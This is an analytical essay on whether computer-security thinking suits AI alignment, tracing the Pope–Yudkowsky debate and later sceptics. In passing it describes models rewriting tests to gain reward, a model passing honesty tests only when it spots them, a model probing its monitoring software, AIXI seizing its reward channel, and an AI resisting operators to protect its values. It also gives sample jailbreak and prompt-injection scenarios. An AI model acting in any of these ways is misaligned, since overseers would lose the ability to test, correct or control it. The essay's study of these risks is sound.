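# Is the threat the user or the model? Whether computer security concepts apply to AI systems

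## Where the question comes from and what the security terms mean

Computer security protects machines, data and networks from people who set out to misuse them. Its practitioners plan for an intelligent opponent who finds a weakness, exploits it, and looks for another once the defenders have fixed it. AI researchers disagree about how much of this approach to adopt. Some users do attack AI systems. But developers also intend AI systems, unlike ordinary software, to be intelligent, so some researchers regard the system itself as a possible opponent. Others think this view misdescribes how developers build AI systems and what goes wrong when they do.

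Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued on the Bankless podcast that AI was all but certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. On 21 March 2023 he replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023), where he put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent. He also disputed Yudkowsky's advice that alignment researchers should learn to think as security professionals do. Pope argued that training an AI to have good values is unlike security because there is usually "no adversarial intelligence" hunting for flaws in the developer's methods.

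A commenter under the post paraphrased Pope's claim as "the only intelligence in our system is sometimes malicious users", and objected that the whole point of artificial intelligence was the intelligence in the machine. The paraphrase goes further than Pope's post. Pope limits the claim to one part of alignment, hedges it with "usually", and grants that a catastrophic enough failure would itself create an adversarial intelligence, the misaligned AI.

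### Adversaries, threat models and the security mindset

An adversary is someone or something that searches for a system's weaknesses and adapts to its defences. For example, a fraudster might find that a bank has blocked his stolen card numbers and start telephoning the bank's customers instead. A power cut is not an adversary, however much damage it does, because it doesn't search for weaknesses or adapt to defences such as a backup generator.

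A calculation in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, shows how much difference the searching makes. Suppose a program accepts inputs one kilobyte long. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose also that 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program misbehave. A random input would still hit one of them with a probability of only 10⁻²³⁰⁰. At a billion random inputs a second, the average wait for a failure would be around 10²²⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Someone who understands the program can construct a bad input directly. Testing for accidental failures therefore gives almost no information about how the program will fare against an opponent.

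The security professional in the dialogue then adds a correction. She says the difficulty comes less from the "adversary" than from the optimisation, by which she means any systematic, non-random force that selects for particular outcomes and so pushes a system into states its designer never imagined. A human attacker is one such force, but a process with no mind or ill will could be another. This matters for AI because training a model is a process of selection.

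Defenders cannot prepare for every opponent, so they write a threat model, which describes what they are protecting, from whom, and what that opponent can see and do. A hospital's threat model might cover the protection of patient records from a thief who has stolen a staff laptop and can access whatever it can reach. Engineers then build defences against the opponents on the list. These defences may also stop an opponent who isn't listed, but only by chance.

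The phrase "security mindset" comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who used it for the habit of thinking about how to make things fail, in contrast to engineers' usual focus on making them work. Yudkowsky's dialogue divides this habit into two parts. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder part is distrusting one's own reasons for believing that the system is safe, and redesigning it so that its safety depends on fewer of them.

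His main example is a file of users' passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. When asked to do better, he encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. He could go on to encrypt the key as well, and use seven keys in seven hiding places. But a single bug that lets the thief read the raw disk exposes all seven keys at once, and every extra piece of hiding code is another place for such a bug. The thief's chances are therefore better than one in ten million, which is what they would be if he had a one in ten chance of finding each key independently.

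Someone with the security mindset objects to the assumption behind all this, that nobody will ever read the file. She has the computer store a one-way hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. At login the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who copies the file gets only hashes, which the system will not accept as passwords. She still restricts access to the file, in case the hash function has a secret flaw, and mixes extra data (a "salt") into each hash to protect users who chose weak passwords. But these are second lines of defence, and the system's safety no longer depends on them.

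MIRI's dialogue also retells a story from the blog *Freedom to Tinker*. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. A man registered the domain and began receiving the replies, including bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. The companies could have prevented this by foreseeing that someone would do what he did, but they could also have prevented it without imagining a particular attacker, by not relying on the assumption.

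Yudkowsky's own application to AI involves no malicious user. He had been discussing how to keep a system from improving itself too far while its programmers slept, and was told that such fast improvement was unlikely. He answered that the design should not depend on anyone's guess about the speed. The programmers should measure the improvement and have the system suspend itself past a set amount until one of them has checked it. Similarly, a system should use only methods its operators have approved in advance, since a list of forbidden methods works only if somebody thought of every method that belongs on it. He went further and argued that a system that would hurt people if it suddenly became powerful is already the wrong system, and that its builders should not rely on its weakness or on the restrictions they place on it.

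In the 2023 dispute, Pope took the security mindset to be a premise about prediction, roughly that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to which lines of alignment research will prove hard or worthwhile. The dialogue presents it mostly as a disciplined way of treating assumptions, which someone could practice without accepting that premise. Pope also acknowledged that both he and Yudkowsky want developers to avoid creating a hostile intelligence in the first place, though Yudkowsky thinks this is much harder than Pope does.

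### Safety and security

Engineers commonly distinguish safety, which guards against accidents, from security, which guards against deliberate attack. A smoke alarm is a safety measure, and a door lock is a security measure. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the fullest recent statement of this distinction for AI and illustrates it with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives and compares his result with the checksum. This catches noise but not deliberate changes by Eve, who also knows the rule and can attach a fresh checksum to her forgery. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

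Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm despite uncertainty in its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as the system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Security involves an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. Others use the terms more loosely, and Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts preventing malicious use as part of safety.

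Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent, but the origin of a problem does not settle which tools will work on it. A misaligned model departs from what its developer or operator intends because of what it has learned, not because of an attack. A mild example is a customer-service model that has learned from customers' high ratings to promise refunds the company does not offer. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as a safety problem, and the adversaries they list are hackers, criminal organisations, agents of states and malicious insiders. That classification is sensible for the refund model. But suppose a model has learned to look for gaps in the software that monitors it. Nobody intended that, so by origin it is an accident, yet a monitor built to catch accidents would fail against this model for the same reason that the checksum fails against Eve.

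### Insiders and untrusted parts

An insider is a party that can do harm through access it was legitimately given, such as a payroll clerk who sells the salary records that her job requires her to open. Locks and passwords do little to stop her. The blog post *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* treats security against insiders and security against outsiders as separate problems, and describes a standard remedy for the insider problem. Instead of letting its staff run any code they like on the machines that serve its customers, a company can offer them a set of prepared actions, each known to be safe, that cover most of their work. The post applies the distinction between insiders and outsiders to AI models that work inside AI companies.

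The remedy is a case of least privilege, the rule of giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. A program that prints invoices, for example, needs to read them but not delete them. A related idea is the untrusted component, a part whose good behaviour the rest of the system is designed not to rely on. Web browsers treat the code in web pages as untrusted and run it in a sealed compartment, so that a malicious page cannot read the user's files. Browsers confine all pages this way even though most are harmless, so calling a component untrusted does not imply that it is malicious.

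### How AI systems go wrong

Other terms are specific to AI. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an AI system and sets its task and limits, such as a shop that puts a chatbot on its website. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages, or booking a flight rather than just recommending one.

A jailbreak is input that a user writes to make a model break its own rules. For example, after a model refuses to give a recipe for poison, the user asks it to play a chemist in a novel who recites one. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, an agent asked to summarise a mailbox opens a message containing instructions to forward everything to a stranger, and does so. In this case the user is the victim and the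 sender of the message is the attacker. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms. Lin and colleagues illustrate prompt injection with an attacker who forces a model past its safety filters to produce malicious code, which sounds much more like a jailbreak.

Reward hacking is scoring well on a training signal or test in a way its designers did not intend. If developers reward a model for making a program pass its tests, the model may learn to rewrite the tests. It has then found a weakness in the scoring, as an attacker finds weaknesses in defences, although nobody has attacked anything. A large part of the dispute is about whether the resemblance extends beyond this.

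### One phrase, two meanings

In the classical picture of computer security, the intelligent party is an attacker outside the system, and the system's components, such as password files and network cables, have no aims. Employees are the long-standing exception, which is why security has the concept of an insider. For most purposes, then, nobody needed to ask what it meant to call security the study of intelligent opponents, because anything intelligent was either an opponent or an employee.

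With AI, the statement that security deals with intelligent components becomes ambiguous. It can mean that security deals with systems under attack by something intelligent, or with systems that have something intelligent among their own parts. The 2023 commenter confused these meanings by paraphrasing Pope as describing computer security as a way of dealing with intelligence "as part of your system", when Pope had written about an intelligence that looks for flaws. An intelligent component may work against us, but its intelligence alone does not establish this. A chess program, for example, is intelligent in a narrow way and attacks nobody. Equally, the observation that attacks so far have come from users does not show that the component could never mount one.

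The dispute also mixes three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether training is adversarial, meaning that the process developers use to adjust a model works against their intentions and gets around their corrections. This question is about learning algorithms and the signals developers feed them. The second is whether the finished model is an adversary that searches for weaknesses in the controls on it. Answering it requires watching what models do when nobody has attacked them. The third is whether a deployed system has adversaries. Both sides of the 2023 exchange would agree that it does, and the open issue is how much of the total danger comes from people.

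Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A training process without malice might still produce a model that schemes against its operator, and a well-behaved model may face thousands of hostile users a day. The evidence can also mislead. An agent that leaks a mailbox after a prompt injection has acted against its user, but the adversary was the person who wrote the message, and the episode is no evidence of what the model would have done without the injection.

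People have taken three positions on these questions. Pope and those who agree with him argue that the intelligent opponents of today's AI systems are people, so security thinking suits jailbreaks and misuse but not training a model to have good values. Their critics argue that the model is also intelligent and would be an opponent if it turned out misaligned, so developers need security thinking from when they decide what to train it on. Others argue that security principles such as least privilege never depended on which part of a system was intelligent, and that they apply to an AI model whether or not it becomes an adversary.

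## The case that the adversary is the user

Pope's case against borrowing from computer security takes up a few paragraphs of *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. With its implicit steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Computer security is hard mainly because attackers adapt.
2. The process that trains an AI model does not adapt to its developers. When they find a technique that instils good values, the process does not change in order to defeat it.
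3. People do attack a model once it is in use, but the attackers are users. The model does not try to break its own rules.
4. Experience with adaptive opponents makes a task look harder than it is when the task involves no such opponent.
5. Intuitions from computer security are therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to train an AI to have good values.

The training process he has in mind is gradient descent, which measures a model's error on a batch of examples, calculates which small changes to the model's weights (its internal numbers) would reduce that error, makes those changes and repeats. Gradient descent has inductive biases, meaning that it tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the examples equally well. These biases may be inconvenient for a developer, but they don't change in response when she works around them, whereas a fraudster would change his methods.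 In the comments, Pope said that the laws governing training are not "thinking back", a phrase he took from a critic.

Some researchers expect gradient descent to produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues its own aim and manipulates training to protect it. Pope rejects the idea of such an opponent in a footnote. He thinks the prediction relies on bad analogies with evolution and unproven claims about inductive biases. He also thinks it fits poorly with the interchangeable, parallel structure of neural networks, and that an inner optimiser would have few ways to influence its own training. He lists these objections without developing them, so a reader who takes inner optimisers seriously has little reason yet to accept that training contains no opponent.

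He also argues that the security mindset can't be much use outside security, because most people find it counterintuitive and more of them would have learned it if it were. This is the weakest part of his case, because statistics is useful almost everywhere and most people find it counterintuitive too.

### A technique that works 99 per cent of the time

Pope argues that a security measure that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it, but that a training technique that produces an AI with human-compatible values 99 per cent of the time is very close to a full solution. The figure is hypothetical, since nobody has measured such a rate for any technique.

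Suppose a chatbot's filter stops 99 per cent of jailbreak attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 50 per cent at 69 attempts, 63 per cent at 100 and 99 per cent at 459. If the chatbot has a million users and one in ten thousand of them tries a single jailbreak, that makes 100 attempts. This calculation assumes that attackers learn nothing from earlier attempts. Real attackers share the prompt that worked, and the filter fails against that prompt every time until the developer changes the filter. Pope notes that ChatGPT became much harder to jailbreak after OpenAI trained it against the jailbreaks people had used.

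A developer who trains one model with the 99 per cent technique runs a 1 per cent risk of failure. A company that used the technique on 100 models, with independent results, would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure, just as the filter would over 100 tries. Part of the contrast with the filter therefore comes from the number of tries, not from the presence of an adversary. Pope is still right that the absence of an adversary is an advantage, because the failure rate stays at 1 per cent per model instead of climbing as somebody learns to exploit the technique.

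But every copy of a model would share the failure. A company with a million human employees, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being dishonest, would have about 10,000 dishonest employees and 990,000 honest ones who might notice and report them. Suppose the company instead ran a million copies of one AI model, with a 99 per cent chance that no copy had bad values and a 1 per cent chance that all of them did. The expected number of bad workers would still be 10,000, but only the company using AI would risk having no honest workers to report the problem. Whether 99 per cent is close to a full solution depends on how bad the failure would be and whether the developer would find it in time. The developer could retrain the customer-service model that promises unauthorised refunds. A 1 per cent risk would be much more serious if the model could hide its failure or do irreversible damage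 before anyone noticed.

Pope expects developers to raise the 99 per cent towards 100 by comparing several training runs. They could have the resulting models check one another, search for inputs on which the models disagree, or transplant part of one model's internal activity into another to see whether the second behaves worse. A developer could also train three models and act only when at least two agree. If each model has a 1 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent.

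Even without an adversary, independence is a strong assumption, because the three models would probably learn from much the same data and the same people's judgements. If half the failures came from a flaw in that shared material, all three models would fail together at least 0.5 per cent of the time, and the comparison would at best halve the original risk. The programmer in MIRI's dialogue made the same mistake of assuming independence with his seven hidden keys.

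### What ChatGPT did, and what humans can withstand

The claim that models don't attack their own rules described the chatbots of March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Pope pointed out that ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI intended in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but failed quickly against a clever prompter. It did not steer ordinary conversations towards situations where it could violate OpenAI's content policy. He also showed answers where ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared to prefer not being jailbroken. He called this a weak meta-preference, meaning a preference about what happens to one's own values.

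The answers are poor evidence because OpenAI had trained both models to talk agreeably about such things. ChatGPT's behavior across millions of ordinary conversations is better evidence. But a chatbot that only answers messages has few opportunities to work against anyone, and Pope himself said that these models could not yet act to protect themselves. Developers in 2026 run agents that write code and use tools for hours, so his observation needs to be repeated on these agents.

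Pope argues that even if a clever prompt can make a model abandon its values, training may still have instilled them. Value training can't require perfect resistance to attack, he says, because humans don't have it. Some combination of pain, starvation and exhaustion would make even the most moral person behave badly, and we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He argues that what matters is whether a person or an AI seeks or avoids inputs that would corrupt it. People try to avoid torture, and an AI that knew it was vulnerable and cared about its values would likewise take precautions. He thinks such an AI is far easier to build than one that no input can corrupt.

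This seems right about what we should mean by good values, and a critic in the comments agreed that perfect robustness was the wrong target. But the critic denied that humans are the successful example Pope's argument needs, because the critic thought some of them were on course to build an AI that would kill everyone. The critic also warned that an AI that guards its values might resist its operators as well as its attackers, because both may try to change how it behaves.

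Corrupting inputs are also easier to find and reuse against a model than against a person. A torturer has one victim, who remembers what happened and may escape. Someone with a copy of a model can try a million inputs, resetting it after each. When one works, they can use it on every other copy. So the human example shows that a person can have good values even if a few inputs would corrupt them, but it doesn't show that a deployed model can safely have as many such inputs as a person.

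### Whether machine learning is too forgiving for security thinking

Pope also argues that machine learning tolerates changes that would break a secure system. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with little loss of performance. They can add together the weight changes from extra training on two different tasks and get a model that is good at both. They can join parts of different models without retraining, or double a model's size, and the result usually still works. Rearranging the steps of a cryptographic protocol, by contrast, usually produces nonsense and sometimes a crippling security hole. He compares machine learning to quantum mechanics, where intuitions from bouncing balls and water waves mislead people.

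His example of a security hole involves the salt in password hashing. The system should combine the salt with the password and hash the result, so that two users with the same password get different hashes. If it hashes the password alone and attaches the salt afterwards, a thief can ignore the salt and look the hashes up in a table prepared in advance. One reader replied that some rearrangements are harmless, since the salt can go before or after the password as long as both are hashed.

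The reader's correction is minor, but the example is a bigger problem for Pope. A system that salts its passwords in the wrong order still logs everybody in, so an engineer who tested it on ordinary users would notice nothing wrong. The fault matters only when somebody steals the password file. Similarly, when researchers swap two layers and the model still performs well, they learn that its performance on ordinary inputs survived the change, but not whether its values or its resistance to attack did.

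The point came up again in October 2023, in a forum debate about whether optimism on alignment was justified. One participant observed that flipping one bit in a program will probably crash it, while deleting random weights from a language model does little harm. Another sceptic took this as a reason to distrust any intuition from security. Their opponent answered that a system's tolerance of random damage has no bearing on whether to ask how someone could make it fail. MIRI's calculation about random inputs supports the opponent by showing how little random testing reveals about deliberate attack. Pope's list does establish the narrower point that researchers can experiment on models freely and learn from the results, which makes their field easier than cryptography in at least one respect.

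### Raising children

Pope says nobody would raise a child with a security mindset. He imagines a parenting book offering provable methods for giving your children exactly the goals you intend, and expects readers to find it appalling. He trusts the comparison with children more than comparisons with rockets or cryptography because human upbringing is our only example of a powerful general intelligence acquiring values. He also thinks the brain and current AI systems learn in similar ways, mostly by predicting what comes next and to a smaller extent from rewards.

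The critic in the comments, who lived with three small children, told Pope to look into childproofing. Parents lock up the bleach and cover the sockets without waiting to see whether the child can be trusted. This only partly answers Pope, and the critic admitted that it didn't necessarily concern values. A locked cupboard limits what a child can do without shaping what the child wants. But childproofing does show that people can bring up a child affectionately and still design the house so that nothing terrible depends on the child's judgement. The critic's other example, a teaching method called Direct Instruction, is closer to Pope's subject. It relies on carefully chosen examples that reliably lead pupils to the right rule. Its designers have to imagine the wrong rules a pupil might infer, which is rather like looking for flaws in a design.

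The comparison also assumes that an AI model would respond to its training as a child responds to its upbringing. The critic thought that people are born with a strategy for choosing values from their surroundings, partly according to how others treat them, and that developers have no reason to copy that strategy. Pope can point to similarities in how people and models learn, but he has also warned readers against importing intuitions into a field as strange as machine learning, and that warning applies to intuitions from parenting as well as from cryptography.

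### What Pope concedes

Pope grants that users are real adversaries and does not object to using security methods against them. He also told the critic that the security mindset would be appropriate if developers created a misaligned AI. But he argues that this future possibility cannot make today's work adversarial, because the misaligned AI "does not reach out from the space of possible failures" to interfere with current research.

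Pope's argument holds for an AI that doesn't exist yet, but it is less reassuring for a developer who has just trained a model and doesn't know whether it is misaligned. Developers train a model, test it, and train it further based on the results, so by the second round they are relying on the behaviour of a model that may already have learned the wrong aims. The argument is therefore strongest for choices made before there is a capable model to test, and it weakens with each round after that.

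### Proof of concept

Another sceptical argument takes its standard of evidence from security. lc's *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), a pseudonymous forum post, describes a rule among hackers, "POC or GTFO". POC stands for proof of concept, and GTFO is a rude way of telling someone to leave. People who claim that a product has a flaw get no credit, however persuasive their argument, until they have made the product fail, preferably in real use but at least in a toy program.

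lc thinks security needs this rule because its experts have every reason to exaggerate. Nobody notices the company that escapes an attack, and people forget false alarms within a few years. Warnings also raise the salaries of the people who give them. Beginners find it easy to invent attacks that almost work, because they underestimate the engineers who have already thought of them. lc borrows a term from chess for the result, "seeing ghosts", which is when a player defends against threats that aren't on the board.

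The post illustrates the rule with an imaginary conversation about fingerd, a network program of the 1980s. A partygoer warns its programmer that the language C makes it easy to corrupt a computer's memory, and guesses that an attacker could overwrite the program's code with an overlong message. They agree to make the code read-only, but that attack doesn't normally work, and a different one later brings down most of the internet. In a second version, the programmer insists on a demonstration. After eight weeks of work, the partygoer shows that an overlong password can overwrite the address the program returns to after finishing a task, sending it to instructions hidden in the password. They can then at least discuss a defence against a real attack, such as preventing the computer from executing anything stored in that part of memory. lc admits that a good attacker would get past this defence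 too.

lc's argument doesn't imply that the model can never be the adversary. Sceptics in the October 2023 debate gave it that use. They said that anyone who invokes security should meet its standard of proof, and that the demonstrations of misbehaving models so far involved only toys. Pope had made a related complaint. Security researchers can usually tell whether they have broken something, he wrote, whereas alignment researchers disagree about what each result means.

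His example was the "optimization demon", a hypothetical self-reinforcing pattern that takes over a search process for its own ends. One forum writer built a small, artificial case in which gradient descent produced such a pattern. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini raised the number of dimensions (the quantities gradient descent adjusts) from 16 to 1,000 and got very different results, which were weak evidence that demons become rarer as systems grow. Real networks have vastly more than 1,000 dimensions, so people drew different conclusions and the dispute stayed open.

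One commenter on lc's post observed that a worked example can show that a security hole exists but can't show that there are none. A list of working attacks will therefore leave out some real dangers, though a list of speculations will include some that aren't real. The most convincing demonstration of a dangerous AI might also be dangerous to build. Another commenter, a researcher, had helped produce examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an aim that fits its training but differs from the intended one. The researcher counted these as proofs of concept, but weak ones, because the models behaved much the same after training as during it, more varied data would have fixed the problem, and the experimenters had mostly set out to produce it. The feared model would behave well in training for strategic reasons, pass any test its developers devised, and then turn on them without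 anyone having designed it to.

Security practitioners don't always wait for a demonstration. A participant in another forum discussion pointed out that cryptographers held a conference in 2006 on defending against quantum computers, when the best proof of concept was a machine that had factored 15. The cryptographers did have a precise theory of what a larger machine could do, and alignment researchers have no equivalent. Demanding proof is a good way to decide whose warnings deserve credit, but it fails as a way to decide what to prepare for when the first full demonstration would itself be the disaster. Sceptics who demand proof are also committed to changing their minds if researchers produce better demonstrations than those of 2023.

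### Sceptics in 2025

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a similar demand in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's supporting material treats the strange behaviour of jailbroken models as a clue to how a more capable AI would act in unfamiliar surroundings. Barnett and colleagues answer that jailbreaks reveal little about this, since we have no reason to expect anyone to choose a superintelligent AI's inputs in order to make it fail.

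They are right that inputs found by deliberate search poorly represent the new situations a model will meet by chance. But they go further than Pope, who takes for granted that deployed models face hostile users. An agent that reads email and web pages will meet text that strangers wrote to mislead it, and a more powerful agent would be a more valuable target. We therefore also need to know how such a system behaves under attack, even if that tells us little about its aims when left alone.

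Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of a friendly AI to suspicion of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence. They also say that people rarely if ever catch AI models plotting murder, despite millions of conversations a day. But the poisoning plot seems implausible because we already know a great deal about colleagues and cookies. We know much less about why a model behaves well, and its developers trained it to seem friendly. Their stronger argument is that a theory compatible with any behaviour, good or bad, gives no guidance. A commenter on a repost of their essay objected that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable, in which case its absence now would be weak evidence.

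Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also worry chiefly about people, including terrorists, criminals and profit-seeking companies. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem for developers to address before and during use. They argue that a system that took its orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. This is persuasive for clumsy systems, but a deceptive one might pass every minor test. For that case they rely on tools that examine a model's internals and on defences outside the model.

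Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Pope about where most of the danger lies, but they draw almost the opposite lesson about security. They have little faith in training as a protection against hostile users, because a model asked for a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud when only the attacker knows the plan. They therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training, and expect the same defences to help against a misaligned AI. They also recommend least privilege, monitoring and automatic shut-offs for AI systems. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that such control is enough without alignment. Pope would presumably agree, since his optimism rests on training models to have good values.

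## The case that the model is itself the intelligence to worry about

The commenter who challenged Pope in March 2023 wrote, "The call is coming from inside the house." The commenter thought Pope had overlooked the intelligence in the machine itself.

### "Thinking back"

A commenter on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* distinguished computer security from ordinary software engineering by whether the system is "thinking back". A security professional has to think pessimistically because somebody will respond to his plans, whereas an engineer writing a payroll program faces no such response and can think optimistically about how it might work. Developers want an AI model to think, unlike a payroll program, so a technique may work on today's model only because the model isn't reasoning about it, and stop working on a later model that is. The commenter concluded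 that researchers should ask, for every proposal, what happens if the AI thinks about it, and called this an extremely basic skill.

Suppose a developer tests a model's honesty with questions whose answers she already knows, and rewards honest replies. If the model can't tell these tests from ordinary questions, it can pass reliably only by being honest in general. If it can tell them apart, it could also pass by being honest only in tests, so a pass is much weaker evidence of general honesty, even though the developer's technique is the same.

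The argument shows only that a technique may fail. Greater intelligence makes it possible for a model to evade the tests, but the model must also have learned goals that give it some reason to answer dishonestly outside them. Similarly, most accountants who know which receipts the auditors check don't use that knowledge to steal, even though they could.

### Where the two sides parted

Pope had granted that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and by the end of the exchange the commenter had accepted Pope's point that training is not one. The commenter described training as a neutral search through possible programs for one that scores well on the developer's chosen measure and data.

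The commenter had also asked about specification gaming, in which a model does what the developer literally asked for instead of what she meant. Pope replied that preventing it was the real work of alignment, that it involved no adversary, and that large pretrained models had brought enormous progress. He cited a study of the language model RoBERTa in which more pretraining led the model to generalise from a limited set of further examples according to the rules of the language, instead of learning superficial shortcuts. Pope took this as a sign that models get better at inferring what people mean.

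Pope and the commenter still disagreed about how hard it is to train an aligned model. The commenter thought most combinations of scoring rule and training data would fail to produce one, so choosing a combination requires a security mindset. In the commenter's view, developers should check whether they want something that optimises X before they optimise for X. Pope thinks many more combinations would work.

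Their argument over ice cream shows where these estimates come from. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for nourishing food, and we, their descendants, love ice cream. The commenter pointed out that nothing in the ancestral diet distinguished a liking for nourishing food from a liking for whatever tastes like it. A developer who teaches by example has the same problem if she doesn't think of an example that distinguishes the aim she wants from one that merely coincides with it. Pope answered that people came to love ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, so developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this wasn't easy. The commenter asked whether he was simply proposing to use the true reward function, and another reader noted that the bad action might not be available during training, just as our ancestors had no ice cream.

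Nobody in the exchange measured how narrow a target an aligned mind is. Training doesn't pick at random among the many possible AIs that would do well in it, so when pessimists sometimes argue that few of those AIs would be good, the count settles little without some account of training's biases. *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, a forum discussion, includes the objection that an aligned mind need not be a narrow target at all. How narrow the target is also depends on what the AI will be used for. One of Pope's readers argued that humans aren't very well aligned at the extremes, and that the extremes matter if one system will make every important decision.

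A narrow target doesn't by itself call for security thinking. Chipmakers work to tolerances of a few nanometres, but they can test for faulty chips and discard them. Their task would resemble security if a faulty chip could detect the test and work correctly until it was over, or if the first failure were irreversible. These two possibilities support the commenter's case better than the number of ways to miss the target does.

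### Yudkowsky's "AI safety mindset"

Yudkowsky had already conceded part of Pope's point in *AI safety mindset* (2017). He wrote that thinking about AI safety is not the same as thinking about security, because the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right. But he called that a large "if" and argued that making everything go right takes scrutiny similar to that used in security.

Yudkowsky borrows an example from Schneier about SmartWater, a liquid that carries a code identifying its owner. The obvious use is to paint it on your valuables to prove they are yours. Schneier thought a better idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police. Yudkowsky wants AI designers to look for similar surprises in the goals they give their systems.

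His central case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent, which maximises the number arriving on a reward channel. Hutter imagined that people would control the channel to train the agent to do what they liked. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel, and by taking over the world if that helped to keep it. AIXI would then be doing what its definition specifies, without any attacker or malfunction.

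Yudkowsky uses logic to explain the likeness to security. A bridge engineer needs to find one design that stands, whereas a security engineer needs a design that survives every attack the opponent can think of. The second task is harder, and success is harder to recognise, because a design that has survived a thousand attacks may still fail against the next one. Predictions about a maximiser have the same logical form. To predict that an AI maximising a score *U* will choose the outcome *x* is to claim that *U*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*y*) for every other outcome *y* it could bring about, so a single overlooked *y* with a higher score refutes the prediction.

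For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Yudkowsky argued that this overlooks another way to earn the reward, which is to build devices that send the AI encrypted streams of zeros or ones and then reveal the key. The data look random until the key arrives, and then they compress to almost nothing.

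This reasoning applies fully only to a system that searches widely and takes the highest score it finds. A critic in the discussion under *AI safety mindset*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment, separated two worries that the entry treated as one. A developer might optimise for X and regret getting it, as with AIXI, or might optimise for X and get a system that pursues something else, Y. The critic thought it defensible to assume that maximisers may maximise really well, but considerably more speculative to assume that gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence whenever it does something impressive. The critic agreed that getting Y was a real problem, but said the entry hadn't shown that it resembled a security problem.

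A defender replied that a sufficiently advanced system may pretend to pursue the goal its developer intended while pursuing a different one, so a developer who has fixed every difference she noticed can't be sure none remain. This makes the problem resemble computer security, but only for systems capable enough to pretend.

### Not building what one would have to outwit

Yudkowsky uses security thinking to argue against relying on strong walls to contain a dangerous AI. He tells a story about a program that requires a password before allowing some dangerous action. The program runs on a machine inside a fortress, and its builder has proved mathematically that it gives only two replies, "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to anything else. But it checks the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a guess that begins correctly takes very slightly longer to fail.

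A password of 20 lower-case letters has 26²⁰ possibilities, or about 2 × 10²⁸. Someone who times the replies can work it out one letter at a time, with at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses. Even repeating each guess a million times to average out network delays would take only 520 million attempts. The fortress and the proof don't prevent this, because neither deals with timing.

A community of experts can find and close security holes until human attackers would find it easier to burgle the owner's house than to break into the system. Yudkowsky doubts that people could do this against an opponent far more intelligent than they are, which would use attacks they had never imagined. He therefore advises never facing such an opponent. A comment on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a forum post about where security problems in AI come from, sums up his approach as never building a powerful adversarial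 optimiser in any context.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* holds that an AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators. If the AI has an off-switch, its designers should first consider how to make it want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard the switch. The rule applies even if the AI would lose the conflict. Designers who rely on a missing internet connection to contain an AI that wants to get online are running a search for escape routes and hoping it finds none. The entry compares this to building a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. Disconnecting the AI is still a sensible fallback, just as engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor even though they don't intend the core to melt.

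Yudkowsky and Pope both want an AI's own aims to be the main protection, but they disagree about whether anyone knows how to produce the right aims.

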